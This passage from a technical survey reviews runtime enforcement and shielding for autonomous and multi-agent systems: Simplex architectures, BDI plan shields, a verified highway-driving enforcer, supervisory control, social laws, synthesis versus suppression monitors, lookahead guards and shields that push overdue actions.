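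*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives each component a contract that includes assumptions about its surroundings, and derives the component's switching rule from that contract. Together, the contracts imply the requirement for the whole system.

### When nobody can prove a fallback safe

Many systems have no verified fallback to switch to. A fixed-wing aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that there is no direct method for building a trusted fallback and switch when a system's dynamics are nonlinear. Its architecture therefore leaves the fallback unverified too, and checks each of the fallback's plans during the run.

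At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the fallback builds a plan that begins with that command and then leads to safety. A checker simulates the plan. If following it would keep the system safe forever, the checker stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, the system carries out the next command of the previously stored plan. The stored plan is safe at every step because the system starts with a safe plan and the checker only ever replaces it with another safe plan. Engineers have to verify only the checker, but they also need an accurate model and a safe plan to start with.

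The main test used simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers hoped it would handle up to 30 other aircraft, but most analysis had covered only two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the checker, which required 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. The checker can also interfere less than the fallback alone. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, much further than necessary, while the checker let them pass at 1,600 feet.

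The simulation may be too slow. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. The aircraft needed nearly a minute to reach the middle of the circle. Simulating a minute of flight for all fifteen would take about 16 seconds on one processor, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. Using more processors would help. A late check would not endanger the aircraft, because they would continue with the stored plan, but the main controller would lose control of them.

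### Shields inside agent programs

The same division of labour works inside a single agent's program. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a programmer specifies an agent's beliefs, its goals and its plans for reaching them. Ferrando and Cardoso (2022), in *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents*, let the programmer attach a temporal logic formula to a plan. A tool generates a monitor from the formula, and the agent uses the monitor to check each command in the plan before carrying it out. If a command would violate the formula, the agent does not carry it out and the plan fails.

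Ferrando and Cardoso's later paper, *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, adds automatic recovery in two steps. The agent first undoes the plan's actions in reverse order, using a list of opposite actions that the programmer supplies. It then tries another plan for the same goal, skipping those it has already tried. If no plans are left, it runs whatever failure plan the programmer wrote.

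In their example, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste at waypoints 1 and 3. The fast plan goes through waypoint 2 and the slow one through waypoint 4. The formula requires the radiation the rover perceives to stay low. If the reading at waypoint 2 is high, the rover returns to waypoint 1 and takes the slow route. The shield does not keep the rover out of the radiation, because the rover measures the level only on arrival. The rover can control whether it moves to waypoint 2, but the formula is about the reading, which the rover can only observe. To keep the rover out, the programmer would need a map or a sensor that predicts the level before the move.

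Some actions, such as spilling a liquid, have no opposite, which leaves fewer ways to recover. The shield also restores only what its own plan changed. If another agent has since moved into waypoint 1, sending the rover back there could cause a collision that the shield did not check for.

Adding the checks to about 1,000 plans took less than half a second. Ferrando and Cardoso found the execution overhead noticeable, but it grew only linearly with the number of commands. Nested plans were the worst case, because each command must satisfy the shields of all the plans that enclose it. For example, ten nested plans with five commands each would need 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 275 checks for 50 commands.

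### Two directions of help

In *Give Me a Hand*, Ferrando and Malvone (2022) describe how verification before deployment and checking during the run can also support each other more directly.

Model checking can fail when agents remember the past but see only part of the system, and monitors help in those cases. Ferrando and Malvone's procedure finds parts of the model in which the agents see everything and verifies what it can there. Monitors then check the rest of the formula on the actual run.

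A successful run proves something weaker than the original formula. Suppose the formula states that A can get across whatever B does. If A crosses during a run, this proves only that A and B together can get A across, since B may have helped by waiting. Ferrando and Malvone consider this weaker result useful for robot swarms, whose members all cooperate anyway. It would not help an engineer who has to guard against another company's robots.

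In the second direction, model checking helps monitors that have incomplete information, such as a camera at the crossing that might be unable to tell A from B. Ferrando and Malvone designed monitors for such cases that can return "undefined" as well as "satisfied", "violated" or several inconclusive verdicts. They prove that whenever such a monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would return the same verdict. Several monitors could share what they observe, but sharing takes time and bandwidth. Ferrando and Malvone therefore propose treating the monitors as agents and using model checking to decide which should share what, though this was still a plan in 2022.

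### Running the verified model

A proof about a model does not rule out mistakes that programmers make when they turn the model into code. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues avoid that step in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* by running the verified model itself as the enforcer. They built the enforcer for a 2025 case study that supplied a highway simulator and trained driving agents.

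The model calculates the distance that a car must keep from the one in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/2β − u²/2β′

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the car in front and ρ is the response time. The car may accelerate at a during the response time and then brakes at β, while the car in front brakes at β′. If the result is negative, d is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, a is 3 m/s² and both brake at 5 m/s². A response time of one second gives a distance of about 42 metres, and half a second gives about 21 metres.

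If the gap is d or less, the enforcer slows the car down. If the gap is much larger than d, one version of the enforcer speeds the car up, and in between it leaves the agent's choice unchanged. The model checker could not prove these rules in temporal logic, so the researchers restated them as invariants, which it did prove. One invariant is that whenever the gap is at most d, the enforcer's next output is "slower". The invariants concern the enforcer's outputs, so proving them does not prove that the car never crashes.

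The evidence about crashes comes from simulation, in runs of up to 100 simulated seconds:

| Driving agent | Crashes without the enforcer | Crashes with an enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid collisions | 10 in 200 runs | 0 in 400 runs |
| Trained to cause collisions | 200 in 200 runs | 1 in 400 runs |

Nearly all the crashes that the enforcer prevented therefore involved an agent that was trying to crash. This shows that the enforcer does not rely on a well-behaved agent, but it is weaker evidence of how much the enforcer would improve a normal one. The strictest version also prevented crashes partly by reducing how far the car drove. It assumed the worst case for the distance, and the ordinary agent covered 80 metres in 100 seconds on a single lane, compared with 970 metres without an enforcer. Once the car in front was out of sight, the enforcer switched off and the agent slowed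 to a halt. With the version that also speeds the car up, the agent covered 1,440 metres without a crash.

On average, the enforcer added at most 6.07 seconds of computing time per run. With two decisions per simulated second, that is about 30 milliseconds per decision, well within the half second available.

### The enforcer's view of its surroundings

The one crash with the enforcer happened because the car could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead. A vehicle in its own lane became visible only as it overtook another one, and with one decision per second the enforcer reacted too late. There were no crashes with two decisions per second, including in 50 further runs. Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures may still occur.

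Like a verified system, a verified enforcer can fail if its model is wrong. If the floor at the crossing is wet and A can slow down by only 0.5 m/s², it needs 2.25 metres to stop. The switch still hands over at 1.875 metres, so A enters the cell even under the verified fallback. Hobbs and colleagues recommend models that allow for a range of possible behaviour. A switch designed for the wet floor would hand over at 3 metres and be safe in both conditions, but on a dry floor it would intervene more than a metre too early. Mehmood and colleagues' checker can allow for bounded errors in its predictions, which took only about two milliseconds for seven robots, but somebody still has to choose the bounds.

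*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) questions whether engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the safety argument. It argues that nobody had precisely stated the conditions for doing so, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. The main controller can affect safety through sensor errors, even though the enforcer never relies on its outputs. Suppose engineers measure how often A's distance sensor fails while A uses one route planner. A new planner might route A through an aisle with reflective shelves, where the sensor fails more often, and the old measurements would then no longer support the safety case.

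## Whether restricting a system in advance and correcting it at runtime give the same guarantee

An enforcer changes the agents' behaviour without changing their programs. Engineers can instead change the system before deployment so that no unsafe behaviour is left to correct. Supervisory control, social laws and controlled system synthesis all do this. Model checking alone does not, because it finds errors but leaves the engineer to repair them. A theorem from 2019 compares controlled system synthesis with runtime enforcement.

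### Supervisory control

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham introduced supervisory control in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) and summarized the theory in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). They treat the system to be controlled, the plant, as a source of events, such as a machine starting, finishing or breaking down. A supervisor follows these events and at each point can prevent some events from happening next. It cannot make an event happen or prevent uncontrollable events such as breakdowns.

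The engineer supplies a set K of permitted traces. K is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

Here L is the set of traces that the plant can produce, K̄ contains every beginning of a trace in K, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. The condition holds if extending any trace in K̄ with an uncontrollable event that the plant could produce next always gives another trace in K̄. Otherwise, no supervisor can restrict the plant to K.

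Suppose a supervisor at the crossing can prevent a heavy robot from starting but cannot control when a robot that has started enters the cell. The rule "never both in the cell" is then not controllable, because once both robots have started, the supervisor cannot keep them from being in the cell together. Ramadge and Wonham prove that every specification K has a largest controllable subset, though it may be empty, and that a supervisor enforcing this subset restricts the plant as little as possible. At the crossing, this supervisor lets B start only while A is parked, and vice versa, much as the shield for heavy robots did.

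In one example, a cat and a mouse are in a maze of five rooms, where each door is for one animal only. The supervisor can close any door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. In the computed solution, once the cat leaves its room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the other rooms. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse use three rooms.

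The computation takes time polynomial in the number of states, so supervisory control has the same state explosion as verification and centralized shields.

### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, began with a plan to put about 100 mobile robots into a Stanford building, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could anticipate every interaction, and robots that settled every conflict as it arose might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that all the programmers adopt the same rules in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a central controller or messages.

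Formally, a social law is a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and a condition under which no agent may take it. The turn-taking programs at the crossing follow a social law under which A may not go on even steps and B may not go on odd ones.

Because a law that forbade all movement would also prevent collisions, Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful only if each agent can still get from any state in a chosen set to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. They prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The problem's size depends on the states of a single agent, not on the joint states, so it does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. However, someone must first describe how the other agents' behaviour under each law affects that agent.

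They also designed traffic laws by hand for robots on an n by n grid. The simplest law makes every robot follow the same winding circuit through all the cells. The robots need no sensors, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot might travel almost 10,000 steps to reach a neighbouring cell. Another law sets one-way lanes on a coarser grid and requires robots to detect their immediate neighbours. If the grid has few robots for its size, a journey that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n, so a 100-step journey on the 100 by 100 grid takes roughly 300 steps.

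Shoham and Tennenholtz see a crucial difference between social laws and supervisory control. In supervisory control, switching off one event does not alter the effect of the others, whereas a social law also makes the actions that remain allowed more predictable. Traffic rules, for example, let a car's programmer count on completing a left turn that might otherwise end in a crash.

That benefit depends on every agent obeying the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume this, and leave open how vulnerable such a society is to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) notes that if the agents have different designers, it may be irrational for some of them to follow a particular law. *I Would If I Could* (2026) treats a law as an update to the model of the system, so that a model checker can test whether the goal holds in the updated model. The test shows what the law achieves if the agents obey it. Runtime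 enforcement does not require this assumption for any agent whose actions the enforcer can block.

### Deleting transitions from a model

Given a complete model of the system, a tool can work out the restrictions and build them in. *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Modal Logic* (van Hulst, Reniers and Fokkink, 2014) gives a method that pairs each state with the part of the specification that must hold there. It deletes transitions to states where that part cannot hold, and repeats this until every state the system can still reach passes. It may delete only transitions for controllable events. The resulting system satisfies the specification and keeps as much of the original behaviour as possible.

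In one example, a printer's ink light may or may not turn green straight after a refill. A separate supervisor could only allow or forbid the refill. Because synthesis treats the system and its controller as one, it can delete just the transition on which the light fails to turn green. Someone then has to build a printer that matches the edited model, which is easy if a program controls the light but may be impossible if an unreliable ink sensor causes the failure.

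### A server that answers twice

*Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2019) compares a later version of this method with a monitor that, like the suppression automaton described earlier, can let an action through or hide it.

Their example is a server that accepts requests, answers each one, and stops when it receives a close request. A faulty version sometimes answers twice. After its first answer, it ends up in one of two states:

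- In the normal state, it can accept a new request or a close.
- In the faulty state, it can give a second answer, which takes it back to the normal state, or accept a close.

The specification is that the server never gives two answers in a row.

The monitor lets everything through until the second answer. It then hides that answer and every later action from the client, though the server keeps running. Controlled system synthesis instead deletes the transition for the second answer, so a server in the faulty state can only accept a close.

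The two corrected servers have the same traces. In each trace, requests and answers strictly alternate, and a close may come at the end. The monitored server may stop after an answer, but this adds no new trace, because a trace that stops after an answer is also the beginning of a longer one.

Aceto and colleagues prove that, for every system in their setting and every rule in the logic that the two methods share, there is a monitor that gives the system the same traces as synthesis does. They construct the monitor from the rule alone, without a model of the system. Since every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite trace, two systems with the same traces satisfy the same safety properties. They conclude that, in this sense, controlled system synthesis is the static counterpart of suppression.

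They also prove that an outside observer can tell the two corrected servers apart. After any answer, the synthesized server always accepts a close. The monitored server may already have given its hidden second answer, in which case the client's close has no visible effect. No other suppression monitor can make this server match the synthesized one. If a monitor hides some other action, such as the first request, the client misses something that the synthesized server would have shown. If a monitor lets the second answer through, it breaks the rule. If it hides the second answer, the monitored server returns to its normal state while the synthesized server stays in the faulty one, and the two can then behave differently.

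The two results are compatible because a set of traces records only what can happen, not what is still possible at a particular moment in a run. "After every answer, the client can close" is a requirement about what is still possible. So is the requirement that both robots always remain able to cross, which no monitor can check.

The monitor in the example goes silent only because of the way Aceto and colleagues translate rules into monitors. A gentler monitor could hide the second answer and then carry on as before. It would produce the same traces as the other two systems, but the client would have a different experience:

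| After the first answer, if the server is in the faulty state | Second answer | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized server | Cannot occur | Close |
| Monitor that hides everything afterwards | Occurs, hidden | Close, but only until the second answer occurs |
| Monitor that hides only the second answer | Occurs, hidden | Close, or send a new request once the second answer has occurred |

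All three are equally safe, but the less restrictive monitor keeps the server most useful to the client. So restricting a system in advance does not always preserve more of its usefulness than correcting it at runtime.

### What happens inside the system

Suppression hides an action that has still taken place inside the system, whereas synthesis prevents the action from occurring. Aceto and colleagues therefore recommend synthesis for internal behaviour, such as ensuring that a program never uses a shared resource before locking it. Suppression is better suited to outputs, such as a message that is harmless to the server but would reveal damaging information to outsiders.

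For physical agents, a runtime enforcer must act after the agent decides and before harm occurs. It can prevent a collision by suppressing a "go" command before it reaches the wheels, but not by suppressing the record of the collision. Even when the enforcer acts in time, suppression can leave a program with a wrong record of the agent's state, as with the planner that lost track of its aircraft's waypoint. If the transition is removed from robot B's program in advance, the program's record still matches B's position.

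Synthesis requires a model of the system's internal workings, whereas an enforcer generally treats the system as a black box (*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, 2018).

### Actions that nobody can prevent

Aceto and colleagues assume that the monitor sees every action of the system and that both methods can prevent any action. They expect their results to extend easily to more general settings.

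Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, examined what an enforcer can do when it can prevent some actions but only observe others. Their enforcer works by terminating the system. One of their policies forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The enforcer can enforce this policy because it can prevent the login, even though it cannot prevent the failure or stop the clock. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request. The enforcer cannot enforce this one, because the fourth tick of the clock breaks the rule and the enforcer can only observe it.

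They prove that such an enforcer can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold:

- The policy permits the empty trace.
- A computer can decide whether a finite trace is still a permitted beginning.
- Every violation occurs at a controllable action.

Checking whether a policy is enforceable is PSPACE-complete if the policy is given as a finite automaton. It is undecidable if the policy is given as a pushdown automaton, which has an unbounded stack for memory.

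At the crossing, "no robot starts while a pedestrian is in the cell" is enforceable, but "no robot is ever in the cell with a pedestrian" is not, because a pedestrian may walk in after the robot.

For finite traces, requiring that violations occur only at controllable actions is essentially Ramadge and Wonham's controllability condition, so restricting a system in advance has the same limit as correcting it at runtime. When the condition fails, supervisory control enforces the largest controllable subset of the property. If the system might always fail to deliver, that subset contains no requests, so the supervisor meets the deadline by blocking every request. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) studies supervisors that can also force some events to preempt uncontrollable ones. A supervisor that could force a delivery before the fourth tick could accept requests.

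Unpreventable actions also break the equivalence between synthesis and suppression, at least as Aceto and colleagues define suppression. Suppose both methods can act on requests to the faulty server, but neither can prevent its answers. Synthesis deletes the request transition, leaving a server that accepts only a close and so never answers twice. A suppression monitor can hide a request, but the server has still received it and may visibly answer it twice, so no such monitor can enforce the rule against double answers. An enforcer that intercepted requests before they reached the server could uphold the rule, but it would need a model of the server to know that a request may lead to two answers.

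Incomplete observation complicates design-time methods too. Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* that supervisory control is easy to compute when the supervisor observes everything, but intractable in general when it does not.

### From one system to several agents

Aceto and colleagues prove their theorems for a single system, so applying them to a team is an inference. If one component sees every joint action and can block any of them, the team behaves like a single system whose actions are the joint actions, and the proofs should still hold.

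Without such a component, the engineers can prevent (go, go) only by having the robots communicate before they choose or by forbidding one robot to go at that step, which, like a mask, also rules out a safe joint action.

### Rules that depend on history

The engineers can forbid different robots to go at different times. Alechina, Logan and Perelli (2025), in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, compute rules in advance that depend on what has happened so far. Each rule, called a dynamic norm, is a state machine that reads the state of the environment at every step and returns the actions that each agent may not take. The system makes those actions unavailable, so the agents cannot break the norm.

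Their example is an intersection much like the crossing, where agent 1 moves between north and south and agent 2 between east and west. A norm with two states works like a traffic light, forbidding agent 2 to move on one step and agent 1 on the next. Agent 1 can then guarantee on its own that it never crashes and that it keeps getting across. Without the norm, it can guarantee only that it never crashes, as with robot A earlier.

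Alechina and colleagues find a norm by adding to the model an imaginary agent whose actions are sets of prohibitions. A model checker then looks for a strategy with which this agent achieves the objective, and that strategy is the norm. They allow the agent only sets that cost at most m, and lower m until no strategy exists. The last strategy found is the norm whose most expensive step costs least. Finding it is in the same complexity class as finding any norm, but both take exponential time or worse, depending on the objective.

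Suppose agent 1 is an ambulance, and forbidding it to go costs 100 while forbidding agent 2 to go costs 1. The traffic-light norm then costs 100 on every second step. A norm that always forbids agent 2 to go never costs more than 1 per step and still meets the objective, because the objective concerns only agent 1's journeys. If the designer also wants agent 2 to be able to get across by its own efforts, the objective must include this, and some steps will then cost 100. *Minimal Social Laws*, an earlier paper by Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), looked for useful laws that constrain agents as little as possible.

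When cost is averaged over an infinite run, there may be no norm with the lowest cost. In one example, the norm must intervene infinitely often, but there is no limit on the time between interventions. A norm with n internal states can bring the average cost down to 1/n, so adding states can always lower it, but no finite norm reaches zero. For objectives about whether a group of agents can achieve a single temporal goal, Alechina and colleagues prove that there is always a norm whose cost is as close to the lower limit on cost as the designer wishes.

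Bharadwaj and colleagues' shields have a cost only when they override a choice. A prohibition has a cost even if the agent did not intend to take the forbidden action. While B is parked overnight, a norm that forbids it to go on every second step keeps adding to the total, whereas a shield that acts only on (go, go) adds nothing. But with the norm, A's programmer knows at which steps the way will be clear. A shield can give the same assurance only if its designer fixes in advance which robot it will hold.

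## How far ahead an enforcer must look, and whether it can enforce progress

An action can be harmless in itself and still make a violation unavoidable. At the crossing with heavy robots, no collision happens when both start to roll, but no later order can prevent one. An enforcer can catch such actions by looking several steps ahead during the run, or by checking the next state against a list of dangerous states that engineers computed before deployment. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, worked out how far one method can replace the other.

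### Guards and deadlock

A transition system represents the agents' joint behaviour, with a set S of states and a set R of transitions between them. The enforcer is a guard, a function that takes the history of the run and returns the states that may come next. The guard blocks transitions to any other state.

A guard that blocked everything would stop the system, so Alechina and colleagues require a guard to be deadlock-free, meaning that every history it allows has at least one permitted next state. Such a guard enforces a specification if every run it allows satisfies the specification. The enforcement is perfect if the guard also allows every run of the system that satisfies the specification.

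In this model a deadlock only halts the robots, because a guard can block any transition. The model leaves out Basin and colleagues' distinction between actions an enforcer can prevent and actions it can only observe. On a real floor, if both heavy robots are rolling and the guard has no permitted state left, they collide instead of halting.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar requirement for agents in an environment whose probabilities are uncertain. It calls a shield realizable if every behaviour the shield permits can be continued in a permitted way, whatever the probabilities turn out to be.

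### A window one step too short

Alechina and colleagues give an example with six states. From s₀, one path leads through s₁ and s₂ to s₃, where the system stays. The other leads through s₄ to s₅, where it also stays. The specification is that the system never enters s₃. The guard has a window of a fixed number of steps and allows a next state if at least one path through that state avoids s₃ throughout the window.

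| The system is in | Window of 2 steps | Window of 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Allows s₄, and also s₁, because the path through s₁ gets only as far as s₂ | Allows only s₄, because the path through s₁ gets to s₃ |
| s₁ | Allows nothing, because the only path leads to s₃ within two steps | The system never gets here |

With a window of 2, the guard allows s₁ and then deadlocks. With a window of 3, it enforces the specification perfectly.

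The heavy robots have the same structure. When both are parked, the system is in a state equivalent to s₀. If both start, they are rolling after one step, at the edge of the cell after two and in the cell together after three. A guard with a window of 2 would allow (go, go) and detect the collision one step later, too late to prevent it.

No fixed window is long enough for every system. If 100 harmless states lay between s₀ and the violation, the guard would need a window of 101. Alechina and colleagues show that for some specifications the window must be as long as the longest path in the model that never repeats a state. If a specification only forbids certain states, a window of |S| steps is always enough, where |S| is the number of states in the model. A path that long must visit some state twice, so a safe one contains a loop that the system can follow safely forever.

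### What a short window costs

The computation needed to check every path grows quickly with the length of the window. Four robots on a 5 by 5 grid have up to 625 joint actions at each step, so there are up to 244 million three-step paths. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method that searches for a safe path by running a simulator. In the worst case it must try every path, and its overhead is substantial even when it looks only five steps ahead. Another method predicts 15 steps ahead in a simplified model that it learns from experience. The paper's own method adds a learned estimate of the danger beyond the last predicted step. These two methods look further ahead, but their answers are only as reliable as what the system has learned.

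The alternative is to compute in advance the doomed states, from which every path leads to a violation. A tool can use the same computation that finds a shield's winning region, but collect the states outside the region. In the example, it starts with s₃, then adds s₂ and then s₁. It does not add s₀, because a path through s₄ avoids a violation.

With this list, the guard only has to check whether the next state is on it, so one step of lookahead is enough. Alechina and colleagues prove this for specifications that impose the same condition on every state, which may also cover a fixed number of later steps. Their algorithm takes time O(|S|·|R|) and also finds the shortest lookahead window that would work without the list.

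Engineers could instead write a guard by hand and then check that it enforces the specification. In general, this check is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and no efficient method is known. The check remains PSPACE-complete for safety specifications even if the guard is a simple condition on states. It is therefore easier to generate a guard that is correct by construction than to check an arbitrary one.

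With several agents, however, S is the set of joint states. For the four robots on the 5 by 5 grid, |S| is 390,625 and |R| is up to 244 million. Their product is about 10¹⁴, or roughly a day's work at a billion operations per second. A tool that needs only the list, and not the window, can be much faster. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) note in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* that solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of transitions, here 244 million operations. But neither method is feasible for fifty robots on a 50 by 50 grid. A short lookahead is enough during the run because an earlier search has already covered the whole joint model.

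Raju and colleagues' enforcers avoid that search because they take the other agents' announced plans as given. For 20 agents on a 50 by 50 grid, raising the lookahead from 5 to 10 steps multiplies the number of states in a centralized shield's game by about 10⁶⁰, but only triples the enforcers' best-case computing time. This saving depends on the agents following their announced plans.

### Agents that can always wait

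A system needs neither a long window nor a list if every joint state has a transition back to itself, so that all the agents can stay where they are. If such a system starts in a permitted state, a guard that checks only the next state never deadlocks, because staying put is always permitted. Alechina and colleagues give this as a class of models in which a one-step window enforces "always p" perfectly.

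Raju and colleagues' theorems also assume that every agent can wait in its cell. With a lookahead of one step, their enforcers behaved exactly like a centralized shield in a test with two agents. With three steps, they found the detour described earlier. For agents that can always wait, a longer lookahead therefore improves routes but not safety.

The exemption applies only if all the agents can wait at the same time, because a parked robot is not safe if another one is rolling towards it. The specification must also permit waiting. The aircraft that has to leave a restricted zone within two steps, for example, would break its rule by circling in place.

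A moving vehicle cannot stay where it is. Suppose a car has just moved four cells in one step and can reduce its speed by at most one cell per step. Before it can stop, it must move at least three more cells, then two, then one, so it needs six free cells ahead. If it has only five, it cannot avoid hitting the wall, although the collision will not happen until its third step from now. To decide whether to allow the four-cell move, a guard must therefore look four steps ahead, counting that move and the three after it. With a window of three, the guard would allow the move and then deadlock.

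The window must therefore cover the whole time the vehicle needs to brake. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 50 km/h takes 2.8 seconds to stop. At ten decisions per second, the window must be about 28 steps long.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, instead compute the doomed states of a vehicle in advance. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast, so they treat a short history of positions as the state, rather than a single position. The last two positions give the speed, the last three give the acceleration, and the last four give the jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. In general, checking a limit on the k-th derivative of position takes k + 1 consecutive positions. They prove that a shield needs to store only the last k, because the proposed next position completes the sequence, and that for every k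 ≥ 2 there are systems in which no shield with a shorter memory works.

This makes the model larger even for one vehicle. With 100 positions on a road, there are 10,000 pairs and a million triples, though most are impossible because a car cannot jump from one end of the road to the other. Cano and colleagues reduce the work further by solving for the limits in order. They first find the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then consider only speeds that lead to those positions, then only accelerations that lead to acceptable speeds, and so on.

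The test used one simulated vehicle on a grid of 541 by 121 cells, with limits on speed, acceleration and two further derivatives. Solving the limits in order took 24 seconds and discarded about 90% of the candidate histories. The direct method, which handles all the limits at once, did not finish within the 60 seconds allowed. In a variant with a faster car and looser limits, the early stages discarded nothing, and no method finished in time. For two vehicles that might collide, the number of joint histories is the square of the number for one.

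Xiao and colleagues' dynamic shields solve the safety game during the run, but only for the next k steps. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that shields computed with a k-step lookahead do not guarantee safety at all times, because a state can be safe for k steps and still make a later violation unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues' simulations had no collisions, which suggests that k was large enough for those agents and their brakes, but it would have to be checked again for heavier agents.

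A remedy is to accept a path only if it ends in a state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. The black-box Simplex architecture does this with its stored plans, and the stricter version of Wang and colleagues' filters does it by making every robot keep enough room to brake. A stopped vehicle can wait, so the argument for agents that can always wait applies from then on. The lookahead window must still extend to the standstill.

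### Why no guard can perfectly enforce progress

Agents that respond to every danger by waiting may never get anything done, so Alechina and colleagues also examined liveness specifications. Their smallest example has two states, s₀ and s₁. The system may stay in s₀ or move to s₁, where it then remains. The specification is that the system eventually reaches s₁.

A guard that always lets the system either stay in s₀ or move to s₁ does not ensure that it eventually moves, because it might stay in s₀ forever. No finite history justifies intervening, because the system can always still move to s₁ on the next step. If the guard forces the move after n steps, it rules out a run that moves one step later and also satisfies the specification. So no guard, however far it looks ahead, allows exactly the runs that satisfy the specification.

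Even among imperfect guards, none is best, because a guard that forces the move after n steps is always stricter than one that forces it after n + 1. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, notes more generally that some specifications have no correct shield that interferes least, even though some agents satisfy them.

If enforcement need not be perfect, progress can be enforced. Alechina and colleagues compute the length of the shortest path to the goal from each starting state and use the longest of these as the guard's window. However, the guard as they define it does not always work. Suppose a robot must travel from its dock to a junction, where it may wait, and from there to its destination. The shortest trip takes two steps, so the window is 2. At the junction, the guard allows the robot to wait because it can still arrive within two steps. The window moves forward with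 each step, so the guard keeps allowing the robot to wait, and it may never arrive. The method works if the two steps are counted from the start of the run, but then the guard is enforcing a deadline, which is a safety property.

Some shields keep progress possible without ensuring it. The shield in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows exactly the actions that keep the system in its winning region, the set of states from which some strategy can still satisfy the whole specification, including its goals. This prevents dead ends, but the system can stay in the winning region without ever achieving its goals. For example, two robots could stay parked forever even though they could still cross at any time.

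### Making overdue actions more likely

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that also brings about progress. It works with agents that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities, as many trained agents do. When a required action is overdue, the shield gradually raises the probability of that action.

To know which actions are required, the shield uses a strategy template, which Anand, Nayak and Schmuck had introduced three years earlier. An ordinary strategy prescribes what to do in each state. A template only places conditions on the actions, so it covers infinitely many strategies at once. There are three kinds of condition:

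- The agents must never take an unsafe action.
- A live group is a set of actions of which at least one has to recur. If the system keeps returning to states where the group is available, the agents must keep taking some action from it.
- Co-live actions may occur for a while, but the agents must eventually stop taking them.

If the specification at the crossing is that the robots never collide and that B keeps crossing, then (go, go) is unsafe, and (wait, go) forms a live group in all four joint states. The template does not specify how often B crosses.

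Computing a template takes no longer, in the worst case, than computing a single winning strategy. A template is also easier to adapt when a move fails. In one of Anand and colleagues' 2023 examples, a system must keep visiting state c or state d, and can reach either from state a. If the move from a to d fails, the system can go to c instead without solving the game again, because the template only requires it to keep using one of the two moves.

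During the run, the shield keeps a counter for each live group. The counter records how many times the system has been in a state where the group was available since the agents last took an action from it. If μ(a) is the probability that the agent gives to action a, the shield first changes it as follows:

| Kind of action | New value |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0 |
| In a live group | μ(a) + γ × missed opportunities |
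| Co-live | μ(a) − γ × number of times taken so far |
| Any other | μ(a) |

It then scales the values so that they add up to 1, sets any at or below a threshold θ to zero, and scales them again. The parameter γ determines how fast the pressure builds, and an operator can change it during the run, for instance when a robot must quickly reach a safe place after an alarm.

Suppose a learned controller for both robots chooses (go, wait) with probability 0.9, (wait, go) with 0.05 and (go, go) with 0.05. The shield removes (go, go). With θ = 0.05, the probability that B gets to go is then:

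| Turns B has missed | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 54% |
| 5 | 38% | 85% |
| 20 | 69% | 100% |

When the share of (go, wait) falls to θ or below, the shield removes that option and the probability reaches 100%. This happens after 18 missed turns if γ is 1 and after 171 if γ is 0.1. Bharadwaj and colleagues' fair shields, by comparison, set no limit on how long B may have to wait.

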